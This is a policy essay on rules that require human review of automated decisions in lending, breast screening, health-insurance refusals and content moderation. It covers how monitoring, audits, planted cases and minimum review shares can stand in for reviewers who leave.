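The rules apply when technology replaces a human decision-maker, or comes close enough that no qualified person is involved. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules cover a lender whose officers merely click "confirm", but not one whose officers meet all three conditions, which gives lenders a reason to keep such officers.

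A business covered by the rules must generally tell consumers about the technology beforehand and let them opt out, but it need not offer an opt-out if they can appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. If 10% of the 1,000 people who apply to Ana's lender each day opted out, staff would have to handle 100 applications from the start. If the lender offered appeals instead, and 5% of its 300 refused applicants used them, staff would review 15. Most lenders would presumably choose appeals, so applicants could ask for a human decision only after being refused.

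### Colorado covers the advised officer

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law.

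Unlike the European ban and the California rules, the Colorado law applies whether or not a person takes part in the decision. It covers any important decision that software materially influences, for example by ranking or scoring an applicant. A lender therefore cannot avoid the law by adding an officer who agrees with every score. A careful officer does not exempt the lender either, so the law gives lenders less reason than California's rules do to keep one.

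Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the business must describe the software's role and explain the consumer's rights. The consumer can correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, understand the main factors behind the output, and consider the available primary evidence, such as Ana's payslips. The reviewer must also not "default to the system output". These requirements describe the reviewer's job more fully than Article 22 does. Proving that a reviewer defaulted may still be hard, because careful and idle reviewers can both have low override rates.

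The business has to provide review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute does not define. A lender that counted only its own losses might find that reviewing a refusal always costs more than it saves, and could call every review unreasonable. The attorney general, who must adopt rules on the right to review by January 2027, could prevent this by requiring businesses to count the applicant's losses too.

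The statute excludes much of the work in which human review has declined, including fraud prevention, money-laundering controls and content moderation. Its review rules also exclude most decisions by healthcare providers and health insurers, as well as medical devices supervised by the federal regulator. Lending and public benefits remain covered, but the exclusion for fraud prevention might exempt a system like Michigan's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the most likely users of such software are exempt.

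The same group notes that Coloradans cannot sue under the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must usually give a business 60 days to correct a violation first. For the law's first financial year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### Fines, requests and added reviewers

Several European regulators have imposed fines over automated decisions. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for refusing to explain why its software had denied a credit card to a customer with a good credit score and a regular high income. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 over similar refusals. Both authorities penalised poor explanations, so a company could avoid another fine by explaining its refusals better, without having more people review applications.

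In 2021 Italy's regulator fined Foodinho, a food delivery company, €2.6 million for many violations, including not giving couriers a way to obtain human intervention when the company's systems assessed them. It fined the company another €5 million in 2024, again partly over automated decisions. The first fine had apparently not been enough to change the company's practice.

SCHUFA's response to its defeat also shows how an organisation can adapt without hiring reviewers. It said most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own. If so, their decisions fall outside the ruling, but regulators would have to examine lenders' files to check. SCHUFA also announced a simpler score based on 12 criteria, which should be easier to explain.

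Article 22 does not require companies to publish how many people ask for human intervention or how often it changes the outcome. Other kinds of appeal give only a rough idea of these figures. If refused borrowers behaved like Medicare Advantage patients, who appealed 11.5% of refusals and won about four-fifths of those appeals, Ana's lender would review about 35 of its 300 daily refusals and grant 28 of those loans, while the share of all applications read by a person would rise by only 3.5 percentage points. Borrowers might well appeal less often than patients, because many can apply to another lender.

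Large platforms in the EU must report how many complaints they receive about their moderation and how many decisions they reverse. Similar reports from lenders and employers would show whether people use the right to human intervention, though low numbers could mean few mistakes, a form that is hard to find, or reviewers who never change a decision. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year on enforcement cases and the time allowed for corrections. The statute does not require that report to include how many people asked for a review or how many decisions changed.

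## Sector rules that name who must decide

Under the general laws, a borrower who is refused a loan usually has to request human review, and lenders need not publish how often borrowers do so. Some sector rules rely less on the borrower or patient to ask. They specify who must act, such as a licensed physician, or the stage at which a person must act, such as the refusal of a treatment. Inspectors can then measure compliance by comparing mammograms with physicians' reports, or refusals with doctors' signatures.

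A count of human reviews shows whether the rule kept the share of cases reviewed from falling, and at which stage, but not how much attention each case received or how long people waited for a review.

| Sector | Who must act, and when | Demands on the reviewer | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| German breast screening | Two physicians read every mammogram | 5,000 women's images a year and an annual test | Usually seven working days |
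| American mammography | A physician interprets every mammogram | Licence, training and 960 examinations every two years | 30 days, or seven if cancer is suspected |
| English medical X-rays | A trained person evaluates every image | Suitable qualifications | None |
| Californian health insurance | A clinician decides before a refusal on medical grounds | Competence in the clinical issue | Five working days, or 72 hours if urgent |
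| Medicare Advantage | A clinician reviews before a refusal on medical grounds | Expertise suited to the treatment | Seven days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| EU moderation complaints | Staff supervise the answer to a complaint | "Appropriately qualified" | "Timely" |
| EU consumer credit | A person reviews a decision if the applicant asks | None stated | None |
| American consumer credit | Nobody | None | 30 days to notify the applicant |

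### Two physicians for every German mammogram

Germany has the strictest of these rules. Its Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) decides what statutory health insurance covers. G-BA's *Richtlinie des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über die Früherkennung von Krebserkrankungen* (2026) requires two physicians to read each screening mammogram without seeing each other's result. If they disagree, they settle the case together with the physician in charge of the programme. They must also consult the woman's previous screening images, which the Danish software could not do.

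The rule has kept two readers on every case even though suitable software is widespread. Vara says its software runs on about half or more of the German programme, though The Next Web notes that the company's figures vary. In the Capital Region of Denmark, where no rule required two readers, two-thirds of examinations went to a single radiologist within 14 months.

The rule has less effect on how much attention reviewers pay, because it sets no minimum reading time. In the PRAIM study, radiologists spent about half as long on examinations the software had tagged as normal as on those with neither a tag nor a warning. Part of that gap would exist without the tags, since normal images are quicker to read.

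However, the directive requires each reader to judge a set of test cases every year, and a reader loses permission to screen after two seriously deficient results. Readers also receive their rates of false alarms and missed cancers every six months. From 2027 the directive will measure these rates against the final result of each screening case, so a missed cancer will normally count only if the other reader suspected something. A programme that drops the second reader without any replacement therefore loses this way of learning what the first reader misses.

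The delay seems modest. MedImaging International's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* (2026) reports that in London screening services, software returned a reading in 17.7 minutes on average, while the first human reader took 2.08 days, nearly all of which must be time in the queue. Two days at the reading stage are a small part of the total wait for a German woman with a suspicious mammogram, which may be a little over three weeks: seven working days for the result, up to a week more for an appointment and another week for the outcome.

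Staff are the larger cost. G-BA's *Beschlussentwurf des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Änderung der Krebsfrüherkennungs-Richtlinie (KFE-RL)* (2026), a draft prepared in July for a decision on 15 October 2026, proposed lowering the starting age for screening from 50 to 45. That would make roughly a fifth more women eligible. The draft does not change double reading, so each woman screened would still need two readers.

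DocCheck, a website for medical professionals, reports that Germany's 2025 clinical guideline calls for an early trial of AI, for instance as a replacement for double reading. The impartial members of the G-BA said in a statement that they expected such technology to go through a formal scientific assessment if a preliminary check was favourable (G-BA, 2025). The rule could therefore be relaxed, but the trials have not yet changed it.

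### Where the German rule doesn't apply

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has already relaxed double reading in a breast cancer programme outside national screening. The programme examines 65,000 to 70,000 women a year who have a raised risk of breast cancer, a suspicious finding or a history of the disease. Two radiologists used to read every mammogram in the programme, according to the health insurer AOK (2025). Since July 2025, the second reading can be dropped if software and the first radiologist both find nothing.

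The programme found cancer in about 1,100 women in 2022, roughly 1.6% of those examined, compared with about 0.6% in ordinary German screening. The second physician therefore became optional first for women who were nearly three times as likely to have cancer. The reason is more legal than medical, since the national directive covers only ordinary screening.

The change may still be sound. Women must consent to the use of AI, practices join voluntarily, and the first radiologist stays liable for the result. The doctors who run the programme expect second readers to spend more time on difficult images. The change also allows an unusually good comparison between two arrangements in one state, though the women in the two programmes differ so much that researchers would have to compare each programme with its own past results.

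In national screening, software can be added to the two physicians but cannot replace either of them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports a test of this arrangement at six sites of one German screening unit between August 2023 and February 2024. According to ReachMD's *AI as a Third Reader in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), the cancer detection rate was 0.75% with the software and 0.68% with two readers alone, a difference of about one cancer for every 1,400 women. But more cases went to the consensus conference, and more women were called back. When a rule fixes the number of human readers, adding AI may therefore help a programme find more cancers but also give its doctors more work.

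### Guidelines that programmes can set aside

Elsewhere in Europe, double reading is often only recommended. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* favour double reading over single reading, and double reading with AI over double reading without it. They advise against replacing two readers with one reader and AI. These recommendations are conditional, so programmes may depart from them. The expert group rated the certainty of the evidence on AI as very low.

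The group already opposed single reading with AI in 2023, and the guidelines still advised against it in July 2026, half a year after the full MASAI results. The Danish region and Linköping had moved to single reading for many women anyway, so the advice did not stop the number of readers from falling.

Italy has loosened its advice on reading mammograms. AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* describes nonbinding guidelines from ten medical societies. I3P's *Breast screening* (2026) dates them to the end of 2025. The guidelines recommend that AI choose which mammograms go to one radiologist and which to two. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention*, Silvia Deandrea, who heads the Italian screening group, says this goes beyond the European recommendations.

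The same guidelines advise against replacing the second radiologist with AI. Under their other advice, though, a low-risk mammogram would still lose its second radiologist. The two pieces of advice are consistent only if "replacing" means counting the software's judgment as a second reading. Either way, the number of radiologists per image would be nearly the same.

### One human reader in America and England

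US federal rules in effect require a physician to read every mammogram. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) defines an interpreting physician as a licensed physician who interprets mammograms and meets the requirements listed in eCFR's *Quality standards*. Every mammography report must name the interpreting physician. The rules do not mention AI, but if only software had read a mammogram, there would be no physician to name. A US hospital therefore could not lawfully use the kind of autonomous reporting that Vara's certificate allows in Europe.

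American rules never required a second reader, so regulators had no such requirement to relax after the trials. AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* describes a study of Ireland's national screening programme in which consensus review reduced recalls without affecting detection. American radiologists recall roughly one woman in ten, about four times the Danish rate. The lack of a second reader explains at most part of this difference, because American women also start screening younger and American doctors worry more about lawsuits.

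In England, the radiation rules also require a person to evaluate every image, though that person need not be a doctor. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* states that only qualified and trained people can be responsible for the clinical evaluation of an exposure. AI may support their decision but cannot legally replace it. The service last reviewed this guidance in January 2023, before the main trial results, and it was still online in July 2026. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) confirms that autonomous AI is "not currently permissible or well-evidenced".

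"Responsible for" sets a loose standard of attention. Someone must put their name to the evaluation, but there is no minimum time and no test like Germany's. The college reports that 56% of radiology departments see no effect of AI on their workload and 37% see an increase, so at most 7% can have seen a reduction. These figures cover AI tools of every kind, but they suggest that software saves little work when a person must still evaluate each image.

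The EDITH trial will calculate what the health service would save by using AI as the second reader or for triage, according to ISRCTN. If the results are good, the service could drop the second human reader by changing its own procedures, but dropping the last human reader would require a change in the law.

### A clinician's name on every refusal

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a physician or another qualified clinician to make any health-insurance decision to refuse, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity. Software can still approve a request by itself. Software used in these reviews must take account of the patient's own medical history, and state officials may inspect it.

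Since 2024, federal rules for Medicare Advantage have similarly required a clinician with expertise suited to the treatment to review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. Under federal guidance, an algorithm also cannot base a decision on data about other patients instead of the patient's own records.

KFF, the health-policy organisation, counted nearly 50 million requests for approval in Medicare Advantage in 2023, of which insurers refused 3.2 million. A rule that covers only refusals would guarantee human review of about 6.4% of requests. Focusing on refusals is sensible because mistaken refusals harm patients, while insurers already have reasons to check approvals. It also means that only patients whose requests are likely to be refused have to wait for the review.

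The weak point of these rules is how much attention clinicians give each case. If they spent ten minutes on each of those 3.2 million refusals, the work would occupy more than 300 people full time. At the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors averaged, it would take about 1,070 hours, less than one person's working year, and every refusal would still have a signature.

Newer state laws try to close this gap with different wording. Nebraska's, in force since January 2026, forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a refusal on medical grounds, though a quick signature might be enough to comply. Texas has since September 2025 barred automated systems from making such refusals "wholly or partly". This is harder to satisfy with a signature, because a doctor who only confirms the software's answer has let it make at least part of the decision. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires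 a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent judgement. None of the three sets a minimum review time, so regulators would need other evidence, such as logs of how long each file was open.

Appeals give a rough test of whether the federal rule improved decisions. If clinicians had begun to catch more bad refusals, patients should have won a smaller share of their appeals. That share barely fell, from 81.7% in 2023 to 80.7% in 2024. The test is weak because insurers already had to involve a physician before 2024, and because patients appeal only about one refusal in nine.

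A better comparison is between employers' health plans that state insurance laws cover and those they don't. These laws generally do not bind employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves rather than buying insurance, and such employers' plans cover about two-thirds of Americans insured through work. The same insurer often runs both kinds of plan in the same state. If SB 1120 works, the accuracy of refusals should have improved more since January 2025 in the plans it covers than in the plans it doesn't.

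Requiring a clinician's signature also does not change the insurer's incentives. In January 2026, the federal government began testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare in six states. Clinicians must make the refusals, but the contractors that employ them earn a share of the spending that the refusals prevent.

### People for complaints, software for removals

The EU's Digital Services Act requires human involvement even later, when a user complains about a platform's decision. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide the complaint "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. The complaint may come from someone whose post the platform removed or from someone who reported a post that it left up.

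The European Commission said in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions since 2024 and that platforms had reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, restoring many users' posts or accounts. People are more likely to contest decisions they think are wrong, so the 30% is not an error rate for moderation as a whole.

Users also complain about only a small share of decisions. YouTube's users appealed less than 3% of removals in the spring of 2020, so a rule like Article 20(6) would have required human review of few of them. Because the rule covers only complaints, it cannot keep the share of first decisions made by people from falling. In late 2025, more than two years after the article began to apply to TikTok, the company's systems still acted on most violating content in the EU without human review.

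The article does protect the appeal itself. When Facebook's moderators went home in 2020, the company could not always offer appeals. A large platform that failed to offer them in the EU today would break the law.

It is less clear how carefully staff consider each complaint, since one employee could "supervise" thousands of automated answers. Some evidence comes from independent dispute bodies, which handled about 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Few users take a dispute that far, and those who do probably have strong cases, but the platforms' own complaint process had not corrected the decisions that were overturned.

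The Act doesn't set a number of days for the platform to answer a complaint, and the user bears the delay. Ana's protest video stays down until the platform answers hers.

### A person in Europe, a reason in America

The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive applies from 20 November 2026. An applicant can ask for human intervention if the lender's assessment of her involves automated processing of personal data. She can then get an explanation, give her own view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell her about this right when it refuses her credit.

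A lender can try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an officer confirm each score. Because the credit directive uses the word "involves", a refused applicant can ask for a review even if an officer took part in the decision.

United States law does not require a person to take part at any stage of a credit decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify an applicant within 30 days and either give the specific reasons for a refusal or tell her that she may ask for them. If an applicant is refused for "insufficient income" and knows the software misread her payslips, she can write back, but the lender does not have to have anyone read her letter.

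Under the European rule, the share of decisions reviewed by a person depends on how many refused applicants ask for a review. The first decision is as fast as before, and only those who ask wait longer. The directive sets no deadline for the review and does not specify the reviewer's training or how much time the reviewer should spend.

It is too early for results. The directive generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not loans to businesses, and many banks make both. A bank that recorded reviews and reversals for both kinds of loan before and after 20 November could show whether the right increased human review of refused applications.

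## What is lost when reviewers leave, and what can stand in for them

When a loan officer overturns a refusal, the applicant gets the loan and the lender gets a record of a case its software got wrong. With enough of these records, the lender can see how often the software errs and whether it is getting worse, and can use the corrected decisions to train the next version. Reviewing cases also keeps the officer in practice. A lender that ends these reviews loses the records and the officer's practice as well as her decisions.

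### Labels as a by-product

Engineers call a known correct answer a label. Labels are expensive to produce separately, but they cost almost nothing when people are already doing the work. *A Multisite, Report-Based, Centralized Infrastructure for Feedback and Monitoring of Radiology AI/ML* (2020) proposes taking labels from the reports that radiologists write every day. The software reads an image, the radiologist reports on it as usual, and a monitoring system compares the two. If agreement drops at one hospital, others that use the same program get a warning.

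*RAISE* (2023) also recommends comparing software with clinicians over time, because software that worked well at first can perform worse when a hospital buys new scanners, a disease starts to look different, or doctors revise their standards for diagnosing it.

Both proposals need a radiologist's report on the image. If software alone clears the image, the only report is the software's own, so there is nothing to compare it with.

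### How less review makes software look better

Many organisations divide the number of errors their reviewers correct by the total number of decisions. Suppose Ana's lender does this with 1,000 decisions a day. Its officers read randomly selected files and spot 70% of the errors in them.

| Year | Files read per day | Wrong decisions | Errors corrected | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
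| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 14 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 500 | 20 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 200 | 25 | 3.5 | 0.35% |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | 1.4 | 0.14% |

The software makes twice as many errors in the fourth year as in the first, but the reported error rate has fallen by 90%. Each year's figure seems to justify the next cut in human review. This can happen without dishonesty, because the number of corrections really did fall.

Dividing by the number of files officers read would give 1.4%, 1.4%, 1.75% and 2.8%, which shows the deterioration. This works only because the lender picks the files at random. If officers read the most doubtful files instead, the rate would overstate errors among all decisions and miss cases where the software was confident but wrong.

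### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Repayment records can replace some of the officers' labels, but only for people who got a loan. Suppose the lender has refused everyone with an old bankruptcy except a few people with very high incomes. If those few repay, a new model may wrongly learn that old bankruptcies are harmless, or it may have too few cases to learn from and keep refusing these applicants. The lender will discover the first mistake through defaults, but it may never discover that it refused people who would have repaid.

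If no one reads a mammogram, it eventually becomes clear whether the woman had cancer, but that can take years. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's software on the mammograms of 115,973 British women and followed them for 39 months, long enough to include their next screening. Of the 2,001 cancers counted, the original screening had found only 876. Another 336 appeared between screenings, and the next screening found the other 789.

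The software's measured accuracy depends heavily on which cancers are counted. It caught 54.1% of all 2,001 cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader. When Kelly and colleagues counted only cancers that the original screening had found, the software's score rose to 91.3%. The lower figure is a harsh test because some of the cancers found later were probably not yet visible. But the higher figure leaves out every cancer that the screening missed, and a programme that judges its software soon after each screening has to rely mostly on figures of that kind.

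### When conditions change

Software can go wrong quickly after a change that looks trivial. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) tested a program at a British screening service, which recalled about 5% of women. The program would have recalled 48.3% at the threshold chosen in advance, and 13.0% after the threshold was reset. A software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled the recall rate, so each version of the machines' software needed its own threshold.

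Such changes are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, most of those in the British screening programme, and found that settings and software versions differed between machines and over time. The audit did not measure how these differences affect AI, but *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) did. It found that using separate thresholds for three types of machine reduced the number of images the software flagged by nearly a third.

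Kelly and colleagues saw the problem develop in a live service when they ran Google's software silently at 12 London screening sites, with thresholds based on older images. Within about two weeks they noticed it was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. They reset the thresholds, which brought the software's rates down to 6.7% and 10%.

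The team could catch this early because recalls are visible immediately and people were reading the same women's images. An upgrade that lowered the software's scores would be more dangerous, because more women with cancer would fall below the threshold and the main visible effect would be a lighter workload. Kelly and colleagues warn that weekly recall and detection rates varied so much that gradual changes would be hard to see.

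Some monitors need no labels because they track the software's outputs instead. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) compares each new batch of predictions with an earlier set. In simulations, monitoring each hospital separately worked better than pooling their predictions. When a hospital had no earlier predictions of its own, the best method scored 74.3% on a measure that combines missed changes with false alarms, where 100% is perfect.

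A change in outputs doesn't show whether the software has become less accurate, because the hospital may just be seeing sicker patients. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) found that its warning signal detected shifts in performance but also rose when performance had not clearly suffered. For some findings, including collapsed lung tissue, accuracy sometimes improved when the signal rose. Someone has to read a sample of the images to tell whether a change is harmful.

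### What Vara's monitor can detect

At a radiology conference in December 2025, two chest radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania debated whether AI should read chest X-rays alone. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Saurabh Jha compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which no pathologist repeats by hand, and thought radiologists should move to quality control. Warren Gefter countered that autonomous reading would need reliable, continuous, real-time drift detection, which he said did not yet exist.

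Nine months later Vara received its certificate for clearing mammograms without a radiologist, partly because of a monitoring system called ATMON. Vara says the system tracks each site's threshold, mammography machines, technical faults, daily performance, recalls and cancers found. If these measures cross set limits, the site returns to full reading by radiologists. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* reports that ATMON can make this switch automatically. Sites that don't use autonomous clearing can also use the monitor, according to MedTech Dive.

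Vara's announcement does not give the limits, so outsiders cannot judge how sensitive the system is. The system should catch a machine upgrade like the one de Vries and colleagues describe, because the software's scores would jump within days, but a slow rise in missed cancers is much harder to detect.

If a site screened 24,000 women a year and let the software clear 60% of them, no radiologist would read 14,400 of the examinations. In PRAIM, radiologists who used Vara's viewer found one cancer in every 7,745 examinations that the software had tagged as normal. At that rate, the site would miss about two cancers a year that radiologists would have found. If the software deteriorated and that number tripled, the site would miss about four more a year.

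At PRAIM's detection rate, the site finds about 160 cancers a year, and chance alone moves that total up or down by as much as 25, so four fewer would not stand out. At the rate in the MASAI trial, the site would have about 37 cancers between screenings over two years, give or take 12, so four more would not stand out either.

Pooling data from many sites helps if they all have the same fault. Vara says its software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month. If all of them used autonomous clearing, a tripling would mean about 465 extra missed cancers a year out of some 20,000, which would be noticeable in the total if nothing else changed. But the effect of a fault in one site's machines would be too small to notice in the national figures. The monitor would get evidence much sooner if radiologists read some of the cleared images, though a single site would have to read thousands to find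 even one missed cancer.

### Who would take over

Returning to full reading also requires enough radiologists. Having two radiologists read each examination at this site takes 48,000 readings a year. If software clears 60% of examinations and two radiologists read each of the rest, the number falls to 19,200. When the monitor ends autonomous clearing, the workload immediately rises to two and a half times that number.

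Germany requires each reader to read images from at least 5,000 women a year. Under that rule, the old workload could keep nine readers qualified, but the new one could keep only three. The site could borrow staff for a few weeks if it alone had a problem, but if a faulty update sent every site back to full reading on the same day, no site would have staff to lend. Car lenders met a similar limit in the pandemic, when lenders that still had underwriters moved only 2.6% of their loans back to human review.

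The ICO's *Human review* suggests that organisations arrange a fallback and agree in advance how long it must last while developers fix the system. A screening site would then have to pay for some readers it does not need on an ordinary day, which would reduce the saving that justified automation.

### Do doctors lose the skill?

Reviewers who stay may also get worse at working without software. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

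Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software, which marked suspected growths on the screen, switched on or off automatically depending on the day, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

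The doctors may have come to rely on the software's marks and searched less carefully without them. They may also have looked less carefully because they were busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long each inspection lasted. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible cause.

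Lost skill is a less certain explanation because, in the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved earlier without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a loss of unaided skill may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier trials. That is possible, but a change in patients or workload could have lowered the later detection rates both with and without AI. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination.

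Later studies have not confirmed the decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Norwegian doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
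|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. The study did not strictly replicate the Polish one, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The inexperienced doctors gained about a year and a half of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

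A Japanese study came closer to the Polish arrangement, with AI in half of a centre's examination rooms for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) analysed 4,712 examinations, half of them without AI, and found no decline in the unaided half. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the rest showed no significant change. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53 and notes that the study was not randomised. Three years of ordinary learning could again have masked some loss of skill.

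Together, these results suggest that doctors who alternate between working with and without software may lose little or nothing. They are weaker evidence about radiologists who no longer read normal images at all, or trainees who have only learned with software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that training with AI improved doctors' later examinations, but they studied only six doctors.

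In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, such as inspecting the whole bowel. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors call their study hypothesis-generating. Practice without AI would be worthwhile even if something else caused the decline in the Polish study, because human reviewers are a useful fallback only if they can still do the job.

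### The rule of three

The simplest replacement for full review is a random audit. A small audit can measure common errors, but proving that errors are rare takes a large one.

Let p be the true error rate. The chance that one randomly chosen case is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that n cases are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who finds no errors wants to know how high p could still be. The usual approach is to rule out any p that would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time. At the limit,

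(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If an auditor finds no errors in n cases, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Error rate to rule out | Files to audit without finding an error | Working days at 50 files a day |
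|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 600 |

If auditors found one error among the 30,000 files, they could rule out only error rates above about 1 in 6,300. The rule also holds only if auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 70%, a clean audit must cover about 43,000 files to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. Auditors who see the software's answer first will probably recognise fewer errors, because of automation bias.

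The number of files a random audit needs hardly depends on how many decisions the organisation makes. TikTok could audit 30,000 of the 42.2 billion videos that users post in a quarter at negligible cost to the company. A lender with 40 applications a day would have to audit every application for two years to reach the same number. Random audits are therefore cheapest, relative to the organisation's size, for the organisations that have automated most.

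Audits can miss an error concentrated in a small group. Suppose 1% of applicants have an old bankruptcy. An audit of 3,000 files would include about 30 of them, and even if it found no errors among those 30, the group's error rate could still be as high as about 10%. A lender worried about such applicants should audit extra files from that group. It should also repeat the audit after each major software update, because the results apply only to the version tested.

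Few systems need to meet a standard of 1 in 10,000. If a lender's software gets 2% of files wrong, auditing 3,000 files would measure that rate to within half a percentage point. At $4 a review, this would cost $12,000, a small sum for a company that decides hundreds of thousands of applications a year.

### Planted cases and minimum shares

Unlike an audit of the software, planted cases test the people who check it. ICO's *Human review* lists "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to see how they respond. If Ana's lender added one file with a known mistake to each officer's pile every working day, it would have about 250 results per officer after a year. If an officer caught 70% of the mistakes, the lender could estimate her detection rate to within about six percentage points.

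Planted files could also keep officers more alert, because they would see errors more often. The files have to be realistic, though, or officers will learn to recognise the fakes and check everything else less carefully. A hospital would also need a reliable way to stop an invented scan from leading to a real letter. A good result shows only that reviewers notice the kinds of mistake that were planted.

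A minimum review share protects the flow of labels, which a yearly audit budget may not do. At Ana's lender, a floor of 2% would mean 20 files a day, or about 5,000 in a working year. If officers found no errors in those files, the lender could rule out an error rate above about 1 in 1,700. The lender should pick the files at random and not let managers fill the quota with whatever is quickest to read.

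Like every rule that counts reviews, a floor also has the weakness that officers can meet it by spending only seconds on each file. Occasionally planting a file would show whether they do. To preserve skill, the lender would also need a floor for each officer, like the German minimum for screening readers, because 20 files a day split among 20 people would be too few to keep anyone in practice.

### Lending to a few refused applicants

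A lender cannot tell from a refused applicant's file whether she would have repaid. It can find out only by lending to some applicants it would otherwise refuse.

Suppose Ana's lender would normally refuse 300 people a day, but approves three of them at random, or about 1,100 a year. The lender earns $600 on each repaid loan and loses $3,000 on each default, and one in five of these borrowers defaults. It therefore loses an average of $120 per loan, or about $132,000 a year. In return, it learns, to within about 2.4 percentage points, what share of the people it refuses would default.

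That average shows that the lender is right to refuse these applicants as a group, but the default rates of smaller groups within it are more useful. On these figures, lending is profitable whenever fewer than one borrower in six defaults. If borrowers with old bankruptcies defaulted only 10% of the time, the lender would earn an average of $240 on each of their loans, and its past refusals would have cost it money.

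The borrowers bear a risk too, since some 220 of them would default each year and might end up worse off than if the lender had refused them. Smaller loans would limit the damage. So would lending only to people just below the threshold, but then the lender would learn nothing about those far below it. A hospital can learn from cleared mammograms at less risk, because having a radiologist read a sample of them mainly takes time, though it also leads to a few needless recalls.

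### Organisations that brought reviewers back

Most known cases of organizations bringing back human reviewers followed a crisis. Michigan restored its examiners under pressure from lawsuits and auditors, and YouTube and Facebook brought back some of the moderators they had sent home in 2020. Because the pandemic caused those absences, the moderators' return does not show that either company would have reversed a planned cut.

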